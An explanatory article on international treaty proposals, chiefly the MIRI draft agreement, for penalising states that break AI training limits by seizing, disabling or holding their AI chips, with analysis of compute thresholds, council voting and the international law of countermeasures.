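# Seizing, Disabling or Holding AI Chips as a Penalty for Breaking a Treaty

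## AI chips and the idea of penalising a state by taking them

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, or AI chips, working together for weeks or months. Several groups of researchers have drafted international treaties that would halt or cap such training, mainly by controlling the chips. Some of the drafts would let the other parties respond to a violation by seizing the violator's chips, disabling them, or moving them to a building where outside inspectors can monitor them.

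No treaty in force penalises a state by taking its AI chips. The relevant material consists of draft clauses, some chip designs, older law on property and sanctions, and the record of weapons that states removed or destroyed under past agreements. One of the drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a complete agreement with commentary, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. The MIRI draft puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition that stops AI development short of systems smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but concede that the political will for it was missing.

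### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train and run large AI models, which mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. It does thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a handful. The H100, which the US company Nvidia released in 2022, has become the standard against which other AI chips are compared.

One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so operators join many into a cluster. In a common layout, eight H100s share a server, with very fast links between them, and a slower network connects the servers. Each chip works on its own part of the job and has to exchange results with the others at every step, so a cluster with a poor network wastes much of its capacity. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, took account of this. It imposed reporting duties on large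 clusters, counting only those with both high arithmetic speed and networking above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold ten times higher than their ceiling. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties.

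Stocks of chips include different models, so treaty drafters count in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. The later B200 does arithmetic roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 4,000 B200s make about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it doesn't reflect differences in memory. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because its arithmetic speed is the same, but its much larger memory makes it faster at some work.

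The MIRI draft defines a covered chip cluster as anything larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The holder must declare such a cluster and keep it in a monitored facility. Even 16 chips can do a lot of computation. At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second each, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years.

### Why treaty designers act on chips

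Ansari, summarising earlier work on the governance of computing power, gives three reasons for regulating it instead of data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so others can detect them. Governments can use export controls and licences to keep advanced chips from a buyer. Computing operations can be counted, so a treaty can set a numerical limit. Chips are also easier to confiscate than models, because a chip is a single physical object, while copies of a confiscated model file may remain elsewhere.

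Few firms can make these chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) trace the bottlenecks in the supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that every leading AI chip needs. Chip design is somewhat less concentrated. Nvidia has the largest share, but Google, AMD, Huawei and others also design chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that treaty parties could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored facility, and could halt production if tracking failed.

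This concentration matters to a penalty mainly because it affects whether a state can replace the chips it loses. A state that loses a few hundred million dollars' worth of chips can usually afford more, so the loss lasts only if nobody will sell to it. Seizure therefore depends on export controls that work and on the violator having no chip industry of its own. That second condition is doubtful for China over the longer run. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese firms were ordering few of the H200s they could buy under licence because they were building their own supply, though he judged them "probably many years behind". Ansari also thinks that the period in which a concentrated industry makes such controls workable is ending.

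Better algorithms also make taking chips less effective, because they get the same result from fewer operations, so a smaller and more easily hidden stock becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into algorithms as well as hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten find that, as the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips fails before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones. Taking chips is therefore a strong measure against stocks that inspectors can find, but it weakens over time.

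### Duty, penalty and force

Discussions of "taking chips" often run together three situations with quite different legal and practical consequences.

Most of the chip relocation in the MIRI draft is a routine duty. Every party, including those that comply with the treaty, must help locate the AI chips on its territory and consolidate them in facilities where inspectors can monitor their use. A company with 40 H100s in an office basement, for example, would have to declare and move them even if no one had done anything wrong.

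A penalty follows a finding that a party has broken the treaty. The party is the violator whether its government ran the forbidden training or failed to stop a company from doing so. A penalty can be hard to distinguish from a routine treaty duty. Koopmanschap and Barten write that hidden capacity is monitored or dismantled once it is found. If it is only monitored, the violator has just done late what it already had to do, and a state has little to lose by trying to hide chips. A penalty in the full sense has to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, for instance by also applying to chips it had properly declared.

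The question of using force arises when a state resists. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, countries start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and may then escalate to other means of disrupting the forbidden development. Inspectors carrying out a removal order are doing something like customs work if the state lets them in, but if soldiers block them, the same order may mean a military operation, which falls under a different part of international law.

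The chips may also be outside the violator's territory. The state where they are located, called the host state, may not have broken any rule. Cross-border renting is common enough that when the US Commerce Department introduced new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in mid-November 2026, it included overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

Four measures recur in the drafts and the technical literature. *Seizure* means taking physical possession of chips without the holder's free consent. *Disabling* means making them stop working without moving them, either reversibly or permanently. *Custody* means keeping them under outside supervision, though their owner may stay the same. *Destruction* means making them permanently unusable. The same chips can go through all four, and the order matters because a party can quickly reverse a temporary shutdown if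 the accusation turns out to be wrong, but cannot undo destruction.

### Official talks in 2026

Governments gave AI more diplomatic attention in 2026, but a treaty on chips or training is not much closer. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, the two sides agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and planned a follow-up exchange for November. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon because both countries treat AI as an area of economic and military competition.

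The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Euronews headlined its report *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. That understanding covers the use of AI in war, not AI training. Progress is slow even on weapons, which have their own negotiating forum. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no firm rules, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

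Treaty ideas came closest to an official discussion at the UN Security Council on 23 September. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). But Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described the United States and China as still divided over whether the technology needs global guardrails.

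None of the reported agreements caps training runs or covers chips already installed. Washington and Beijing treat chips as a trade dispute. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the Shenzhen meeting left unresolved. Another meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Export controls, the only form of chip denial that governments now use on a large scale, apply before a sale, whereas a treaty penalty would have to reach chips already installed and running.

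### A state with 10,000 undeclared chips

Suppose a treaty like the MIRI draft is in force. A party declared its chips when it joined, but inspectors later find a data centre on its territory holding another 10,000 H100-equivalents that it never declared. At the 2025 price, this hardware cost a little over $300 million. It is about 1/2,000 of the world's stock of leading AI chips, and more than 600 times what the draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

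An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone need

10,000 × 700 W = 7,000,000 W = 7 MW.

Cooling and other equipment bring the site to around 10 MW. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above this size but may miss smaller ones. A violator's site would be harder to find with newer hardware, because the same capacity in B200s, at about 1,000 watts each, needs only 4 MW for the chips.

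For speed, an H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the eight-bit number format that some developers use for training. No training run keeps its chips fully busy, and half the maximum, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume in their own cost estimates, leaves about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Then

10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second = 10¹⁹ FLOP per second,

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁹ FLOP per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 1.2 days.

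The hidden site could reach the treaty's absolute ceiling in little more than a day, and the threshold for compulsory monitoring in 17 minutes. These estimates assume favourable conditions for the violator. A poor network or unpractised staff might double or triple the time, but the site would still reach the ceiling in a few days. In a month at full rate, it would perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 26 times the ceiling. By then a forbidden model might well exist. Removing the chips would not eliminate that model, but it would prevent the next one from being trained there and limit how many copies of the existing one the site could run.

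The other parties would have to settle what the current drafts allow them to order, whether a first offence of this size justifies taking the chips or only sealing them, and what legal authority they would have if the state objected. Someone would also have to determine whether the chips can be switched off remotely before inspectors arrive. Even if the state cooperates, inspectors must confirm that there are 10,000 chips and not 12,000, and then remove them. Someone must then either store the chips under a guard whom both the violator and its accusers trust, or destroy them in a way that convinces states that were not present. Some of the chips may belong to a foreign cloud company that knew nothing of the breach and wants compensation. The state may also refuse to cooperate and keep the chips running.

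## What draft treaties say should happen to a violator's chips

Four of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles deal with shutting down AI chips or taking them away. Article VII covers chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, Article XI covers violations, Article XII covers coercion as a last resort, and Article XV covers states that leave the treaty. Two bodies would apply these articles. The Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, sets policy and judges violations. The Coalition Technical Body, a specialist staff under a Director-General whom the Council appoints, coordinates monitoring.

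Scher and colleagues say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration for negotiators to rewrite. Its exact wording still matters because small differences determine who could lose chips.

### Powering off chips that inspectors cannot verify

Under Article VII, parties accept continuous monitoring of their declared clusters. The possible methods range from resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras to mechanisms on the chips themselves. Paragraph 1(d) adds remote deactivation, which the Executive Council could use to disable chips when it cannot verify compliance. All the methods are optional, so the Technical Body might never ask for this one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also provides for on-chip mechanisms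 but does not mention deactivation.

Paragraph 3, which appears in both versions, needs no special hardware. If the Technical Body judges that current methods give too little assurance about some AI hardware, the operator must power it off. Inspectors or another approved method then confirm that it stays off. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* describes this as shutting down the facility.

Neither paragraph requires proof of a violation. An honest operator whose monitoring equipment fails could lose the use of its chips for a while, just as a state caught in the middle of a forbidden run would. This makes powering off a weak punishment but a useful first step, since it is also quick and leaves the chips in their racks.

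Article VII applies less clearly to the example of 10,000 undeclared H100-equivalents. Most of the article concerns declared clusters, but paragraph 3 refers to AI hardware in general, so the Technical Body could plausibly apply it to a newly discovered hidden site. Remote deactivation would probably not work there, because a state that hides chips from inspectors has no reason to fit them with a mechanism that lets outsiders disable them.

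### Ordering a violator to give up hardware

The nearest thing to a formal penalty is in Article XI, on disputes. A party that suspects another notifies it, the Director-General and the Council. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they think that even five may be too many. At the 10¹⁹ FLOP per second of the example site,

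5 days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is more than four times the treaty's ceiling for a training run. The site could finish a forbidden model before the explanation was due.

An accuser that is not satisfied with the explanation can take the matter to the Council, which may ask the Technical Body for documents or hold closed technical sessions. If the Council finds a violation, paragraph 3 allows it to require extra monitoring or restrictions, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, which are other forms of coercion ranging from sabotage to military force. The Council can only call for or recommend the two harshest measures, so a relinquishment order, which requires a party to hand over hardware, is the most severe measure it can impose by itself.

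The order may cover more than chips. The draft defines AI hardware to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling, so the Council could also take the equipment in a data hall that replacement chips would need. Article XI does not limit the order to hardware involved in the violation, so the Council could take chips that the violator had properly declared. It could also take as little as a single rack. Article XII requires Protective Actions to be necessary and proportionate, but Article XI has no such test for relinquishment.

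The clause reads, in full, "Require relinquishment of AI hardware", and does not identify who would collect the hardware. The Technical Body coordinates monitoring that the parties largely carry out themselves, and the draft gives it no transport service or police. The violator's own contractors would probably pack the chips while foreign inspectors watched, since Article V lets inspectors observe any transfer of chips.

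The draft treaty also sets no deadline. An ordinary transfer under Article V requires 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval, but a party can make an emergency transfer for safety or security reasons and report it as soon as practicable. The example site would perform another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it ran at full speed for 14 more days, so the Council would want the chips powered off well before anyone moved them.

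The draft does not specify when, or on what conditions, a violator would get its hardware back. The duration matters because AI chips lose value quickly, and Scher and colleagues, in their notes on chip production, put the usual life of a chip at only a few years. If chips sat in a sealed warehouse for three or four years, their owner would lose nearly as much as if they had been confiscated, even while keeping legal title.

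It is also unsettled whether a violator would still own its chips, because "relinquishment" can mean giving up ownership or only possession. Routine consolidation of chips is a kind of custody in which owners keep their chips as property and may keep using them remotely for permitted work. A violator on the same terms would lose little besides secrecy.

Some of these gaps exist because the treaty text is a first draft. Scher and colleagues leave many technical details to annexes that negotiators would write later, and they flag where an annex is needed, such as for the methods of destroying chips. They do not flag the relinquishment clause. If negotiators copied that clause unchanged, they would first argue about its meaning during a crisis.

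### Surrender under coercion and removal on withdrawal

Article XII, paragraph 3 lists the interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters as Protective Actions, along with cyber sabotage and military action to disable or destroy hardware. A party may take these actions if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the treaty. Except in emergencies, it must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

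Article II makes the evidence easier to supply by creating a presumption that unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. The presumption depends on training, so keeping ten thousand undeclared chips in their boxes would break the duty to declare them but would not clearly justify seizure under Article XII. If the same chips were used for an unreported training run, the run would pass the reporting threshold within minutes, and the presumption would then apply.

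Under Paragraph 7, Protective Actions end if the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, the acting state decides that the threat has abated, or someone verifies that the violator has surrendered or destroyed its chip clusters or other critical assets. A violator can therefore dependably end the coercion by handing over its chips, but a state that stopped training and convinced the inspectors might keep its hardware.

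A state that leaves the treaty would lose much more. Article XV allows withdrawal with twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing state must move all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment out of its territory and into Council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. This duty covers declared chips and applies even if the state has not violated the treaty. After leaving, the state can still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires 90 days' notice.

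The difference between the two articles gives a violator a reason to stay in the treaty. Under Article XI, the example state might lose 10,000 chips, or more if the Council chose. If it withdrew to escape the order, it would have to give up everything above the 16-chip limit. But a state determined to build a forbidden system may still ignore that duty. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite Security Council sanctions.

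### Who could order whom

The Executive Council takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and a proposal without consensus fails. MIRI describes the Council as governing "by unanimous consensus". Scher and colleagues do not define "proactive". An accuser might argue that ruling on a violation is reactive and therefore exempt, but the draft provides no other rule for reactive decisions. Article XI does not require an accused member to step aside.

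If the 10,000 chips were found in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, the accused government could block the finding of a violation, and with it the relinquishment order, because the finding requires consensus. It could block a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, for the same reason. It could also veto a Technical Body decision to switch off the chips, because each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

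Majority voting would not remove either member's veto, since the Council has only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to vote yes. If the accused had to abstain, its rival would be the only judge. MIRI writes that the Council may serve as a neutral arbitrator, which is reasonable for a dispute between two other parties but not for one between the United States and China. Neither could be ordered to give up chips against its will. Either might agree to an order, most plausibly when a private company had hidden the chips and the government was glad to give them up.

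The Council could therefore order only states without a veto to relinquish their chips. If the example state were a smaller party, the Council could issue that order once the United States and China agreed, though either could protect an ally by refusing. Enlarging the Council would protect more states, because each new member could also block an order. MIRI expects the two founders to be the Council's members "initially and perhaps ultimately", and the abstract of a conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 still describes a coalition led by the United States and China.

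The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site (the book draft) works differently. Its Council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties elect. Each has one vote, and the text mentions no veto. A quorum is ten members, so the five permanent members could not block a meeting by staying away. A relinquishment order needs a majority, which means eight votes if the rule counts all members, or as few as six if it counts only those present. In principle, this Council could order the United States or China to surrender its chips.

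The change made the treaty easier for the two main powers to accept. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would be viable without them, that the Council should reflect their actual weight, and that a small body can react faster. Neither government is likely to sign a treaty under which eight other states could order its data centres emptied, and it is hard to see who would carry out such an order. But a violation by either of them might never produce an agreed finding. Other states would then have to act on their own reading of the evidence, which the accused would dispute.

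Any party can still sanction a Council member on its own or take Protective Actions against it. The Council reviews Protective Actions afterwards, but this review also requires consensus, so a Council member that seized chips without good cause could block its own reprimand.

The other measures are less drastic and consist of withholding approvals that the treaty ordinarily requires. Article IV requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and either can refuse. The Council must agree by consensus to sales of chip-making equipment between parties. The Technical Body must approve each transfer of chips, and a Council member could presumably veto that approval. If China were caught with a hidden site, the United States could stop China's lawful mid-sized training runs and its imports of chips and chip-making equipment without a ruling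 that China had broken the treaty, and China could do the same to the United States.

A veto protects a violator if its chips keep running unless the Council acts, but hurts the violator if training or a sale must wait for approval. The book draft is weaker here because it lets a party start a mid-sized training run if the agency has not answered or asked for more time within 30 days. A treaty would have more leverage over its most powerful members if more of their activities depended on permissions that expire.

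### Three options that the draft leaves out

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger mechanisms in their notes on withdrawal, but left them out of the articles because they wanted only minimal deterrence. All three would let someone act without the violator's consent.

Under the most drastic option, the United States and China would install *mutual kill switches* in covered chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's. Article VII already allows remote deactivation, but the Council controls the switch and both members have to agree. A mutual switch would require only one government's decision, so a mistaken accusation, or an intruder who gained control of the switch, could destroy a country's stock of monitored AI chips. Each side might hesitate because the other could retaliate, but only if a country could still use its switch after its own chips were shut off.

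*Multilateral licensing* is gentler. Manufacturers would build a lock into every new AI chip, and the chip would work only while several parties kept approving its operating licence, a digital permission to run. If one country left the treaty, the others could withhold approval, and its chips would stop working. They could presumably restore approval later, so a country penalised by mistake would lose time but not its hardware. Only new chips would have the lock, however, so older ones would keep running.

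The remaining option is to put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. This needs no new chip technology, but it does require new data centres and a host that both powers trust and neither could intimidate. The host would also gain a great deal of influence over both powers' economies.

None of these would do much about 10,000 chips that a state had secretly acquired and kept at home. A kill switch in the state's declared clusters would punish it for the hidden site, perhaps with a loss many times larger than the site itself, but the hidden site would go on training. The threat might deter a state from cheating, but once the cheating had started, someone would still have to find the site and cut its power.

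Scher and colleagues also discuss the more radical option of decommissioning everyone's existing chips and their supply chain. A state that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, instead of starting with a large stock. They rejected this option because it would also end the permitted uses of AI. The treaty needs penalty clauses for chips only because it lets countries keep chips under supervision.

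### Withholding new chips

The milder alternative is to let a violator keep its chips but refuse to sell it more. Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on this idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025). An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Belfield compares the agreement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

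Other proposals rely more on chip design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that combines tamper-proof limits on computation and offline licences with export controls and production caps. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would enforce limits with chips that need a regularly renewed cryptographic permission to keep running.

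| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Seizure or forced surrender | Scher and colleagues and the book draft: relinquishment after a finding of violation, seizure as a last resort |
| Disabling | Scher and colleagues: remote deactivation and powering off; the book draft: powering off; Al Ramiah and colleagues: offline licences; Aguirre: renewable permissions |
| Custody | Scher and colleagues and the book draft: transfer to outside control on withdrawal |
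| Denial of supply | Scher and colleagues and the book draft: presumption against sales to non-parties; Al Ramiah and colleagues: export controls and production caps; Belfield: no imports without certification |

Denial has practical advantages over seizure. Nobody has to enter the violator's territory, count its machines or take property from an owner who may be innocent. A supplier can also act alone, so the violator cannot use its vote to block the penalty. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have no seat on the MIRI draft's initial Council, but they could in principle refuse to supply the United States with lithography machines or finished chips, although their dependence on American protection makes that unlikely.

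The MIRI draft denies chips mainly to states outside the treaty. It presumes that sales to non-parties will be refused and that sales between parties will be approved. Article XI doesn't expressly remove the presumption of approval from a violator, so the example state could hand over 10,000 chips and apply to buy 10,000 more. The Council could prevent this by adding a restriction, or the Technical Body could refuse the transfer, but a well-drafted penalty clause would suspend the violator's purchases automatically.

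Another gap is that non-parties could still rent computing power inside member states, where inspectors would monitor its use. Scher and colleagues note that the parties could ban this as well, and could even cut off non-parties' online access to AI models. Without such a ban, a state under a chip embargo would keep much of the economic benefit of AI, which would weaken the penalty but also make it easier to maintain for years.

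The main drawback of an embargo is that it would take years to wear down the example state's stock of chips, and the hidden site could break the treaty's ceiling many times before then. Better algorithms could meanwhile more than make up for the chips that fail. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued despite the treaty's research ban, the same 10,000 chips could do after two years what would have taken 90,000 at the start.

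How much it matters that an embargo leaves a hidden site running depends on how dangerous a single violation is. The preamble to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* rates the risks from AI as at least as severe as those from nuclear war, and the MIRI draft treats one superintelligent system anywhere as a threat to everyone. On that view, a penalty that leaves the site running is inadequate. If the harm comes instead from a state gradually building up more computing power than its rivals, an embargo targets that buildup directly and carries much less risk of a military confrontation.

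## Choosing a measure and the legal authority for it

States are mostly free to stop selling chips to one another. Switching off, removing or destroying chips that another state already has is harder to justify, because it usually breaks a promise to that state or intrudes on its territory. Whoever does it needs a legal ground, and there are three possible ones: the violator's consent, given when it joined the treaty; the general law on how states may respond to a breach; and an order from the UN Security Council.

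Much of the general law comes from a set of articles, with a commentary, drafted by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001) contains the final text. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of the text as a statement of customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed anything.

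### Consent in the treaty

Under Article 20 of the 2001 Articles, a state cannot complain of an act to which it validly consented, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. A state that ratifies a clause on handing over AI hardware has agreed that the treaty body may order a handover. It may dispute whether it broke the treaty, but it can't call the order an unlawful interference.

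Consent has limits, so the treaty's wording matters. The MIRI draft's term, "relinquishment", covers removal and probably storage. It doesn't obviously cover destruction, since a state can agree to give something up without agreeing that others may destroy it. The draft mentions destruction only in its articles on coercion and withdrawal. A treaty meant to let its members destroy a violator's chips should say so and name the finding that triggers this power.

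A government's consent doesn't give it power under its own law to take chips from a private company. If its courts block the handover, the state is still in breach, because Article 32 bars it from using domestic law as an excuse. Parties would avoid this by passing the necessary legislation when they join.

When a violator's chips are in another country, the violator cannot consent to enforcement there on the host state's behalf. The simplest solution is for the host state to act itself. It needs no international authority to send police to a data centre on its own territory, although it may have obligations to the foreign owner.

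If a violator that consented to the measure later refuses entry, it breaches the treaty again, but that doesn't automatically entitle the other parties to send soldiers.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes to make another state stop breaching its obligations. Article 22 of the Articles on State Responsibility excuses such an act if it meets the conditions in Articles 49 to 54. Treaty parties would need to rely on countermeasures if the treaty had no penalty clause, or if a veto kept the treaty's own council from imposing a penalty.

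A state taking a countermeasure can only temporarily stop performing obligations it owes to the violator, so whether a penalty counts as a countermeasure depends on what the state had promised. If the treaty obliges members to keep renewing operating licences for declared chips that do permitted work, a member that stops renewing them breaks its promise and must justify this as a countermeasure. If the treaty leaves renewal to each member's discretion, refusing breaks no promise, so drafters can make a penalty easier to apply by promising less. The International Law Commission calls unfriendly but lawful conduct of this kind *retorsion*, gives embargoes as an example, and leaves it outside the rules on countermeasures.

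Custody can also qualify if the chips are already within the acting state's reach, for instance in a data centre on its territory. Keeping them there resembles freezing a foreign government's bank account. Western governments froze Russian central bank reserves in 2022 and held back for years from confiscating them, partly because a freeze is easier to defend in law. If the chips are in the violator's own buildings, foreign inspectors are unlikely to get 10,000 of them past unwilling guards without force, which Article 50 rules out.

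**Who may act.** Only an injured state may take countermeasures under these rules. Where states owe a duty to a whole group, Article 42 counts a member as injured if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of all the others. The standard example of the second kind is a breach of a disarmament treaty, since each party disarms only because the rest do. A cap on training works similarly, so any party could plausibly claim to be injured by a secret training run, but a late declaration would hardly change anyone's position. Article 54 leaves uninjured states free to take "lawful measures" without settling whether these include countermeasures. In 2001 the International Law Commission described countermeasures by uninjured states as controversial.

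**Reversibility.** Article 49 requires states to choose, as far as possible, measures that let them resume their obligations later. The reason is easy to see if an accusation turns out to be false. Suppose the accuser withholds licences for 10,000 H100s for two weeks, and that each chip would have earned $2 an hour. The owner loses

10,000 chips × 24 hours × 14 days × $2 ≈ $6.7 million.

Destroying the same chips would cost a little over $300 million at 2025 prices, not counting the wait for replacements. The accuser could be liable in either case, because a state that takes countermeasures based on its own reading of the evidence bears the risk of being wrong, even if it acted in good faith.

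The duty to choose a reversible measure is not absolute, but an accuser would usually find it hard to argue that only destruction would work, because anyone close enough to destroy chips by ordinary means can usually unplug or remove them instead. In the International Law Commission's view, inflicting irreparable damage could amount to punishment, and countermeasures may not be punitive. Destruction therefore needs consent or a Security Council order. Custody is much easier to justify, but it becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts, because the chips go out of date in storage.

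**Proportionality.** Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, considering the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. Two cases give a rough idea of the limit. In 1978, an arbitral tribunal accepted an American countermeasure that was not equivalent to the French action that prompted it. France had refused to let an American airline switch to smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States had moved to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected as disproportionate Czechoslovakia's diversion of most of the Danube's water in a stretch it shared with Hungary, even though Hungary had broken a treaty by abandoning their joint dam project.

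A countermeasure need not involve the same kind of obligation as the breach, but it is easier to defend if the two are closely related. For example, licences for 10,000 declared chips could be withheld until a state opens its hidden site. Shutting off every declared AI chip in the country, including those that run hospital software, looks more like Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, which the International Court of Justice found disproportionate in 1997. It could also violate the rule that countermeasures must respect fundamental human rights.

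This comparison is difficult because people can disagree about how serious a breach is. If one unauthorised system could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues believe, a national shutdown might be a restrained response to a forbidden training run. A judge who thought the danger speculative would find the shutdown wildly excessive. The treaty could reduce the disagreement by setting a fixed scale of penalties, such as suspending up to three times the undeclared capacity for up to two years.

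Article 52 requires an injured state to demand compliance, give notice of its countermeasures and offer to negotiate. The state may skip the notice and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights. It would have a good case for urgency if a site could reach the treaty's training ceiling in about 1.2 days. Countermeasures must stop if the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions. The MIRI draft's Executive Council is a political body, so a complaint before it would probably not require countermeasures to stop.

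A treaty can also replace these general rules with its own. The European Union's treaties exclude countermeasures between members, and members of the World Trade Organization need authorisation before they retaliate under its agreements. Copying those models would be risky here, because if every response needed the treaty council's approval, a veto would also block countermeasures. The treaty should therefore expressly preserve the right to take them.

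Countermeasures against a violator cannot excuse a breach of duties towards an innocent host state. They may cause incidental losses, and a foreign company that loses business when a licence lapses may have no claim under this body of law. But if the acting state had promised the host that its data centres would keep running, the violator's misconduct would not release the acting state from that promise. It could instead plead necessity under Article 25 if the act were the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Even then, Article 27 leaves open whether it must compensate for the damage.

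### Suspending the treaty towards the violator

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if a party violates a provision essential to a treaty's purpose, the other parties can unanimously agree to suspend all or part of the treaty in their relations with it. A party specially affected by the breach can do this alone. Suspension removes the duty for a time, whereas a countermeasure leaves the duty in place and excuses the failure to perform it. The Convention requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

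Suspension under Article 60 suits the benefits of a chip treaty, such as renewed licences, approved imports and permission for mid-sized training runs, but it is a poor fit for the limits. If the other parties suspended the cap on training, they would be free to build what the treaty is meant to prevent. Article 60 also doesn't give anyone a right to the violator's hardware.

### An order from the Security Council

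Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives the Security Council the widest authority. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order economic and other non-military measures under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42. It decides for itself what counts as a threat, and in 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in Africa. Its decisions bind all UN members and prevail over their other treaties, so they could apply to a host state that never joined the chip treaty. The Council can also order destruction, as it did for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons in Resolution 687.

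A UN Security Council decision to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member can vote on these measures even when it is the country accused of breaking the treaty. The five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can therefore block measures against themselves and their allies.

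The United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council and would have one in the MIRI draft's Executive Council. Leaving aside claims of self-defence, the other parties could lawfully destroy either country's chips only with its government's agreement. Without that agreement, they would have to rely on withholding things the government wants and being able to restore them later.

### Penalty or return to compliance

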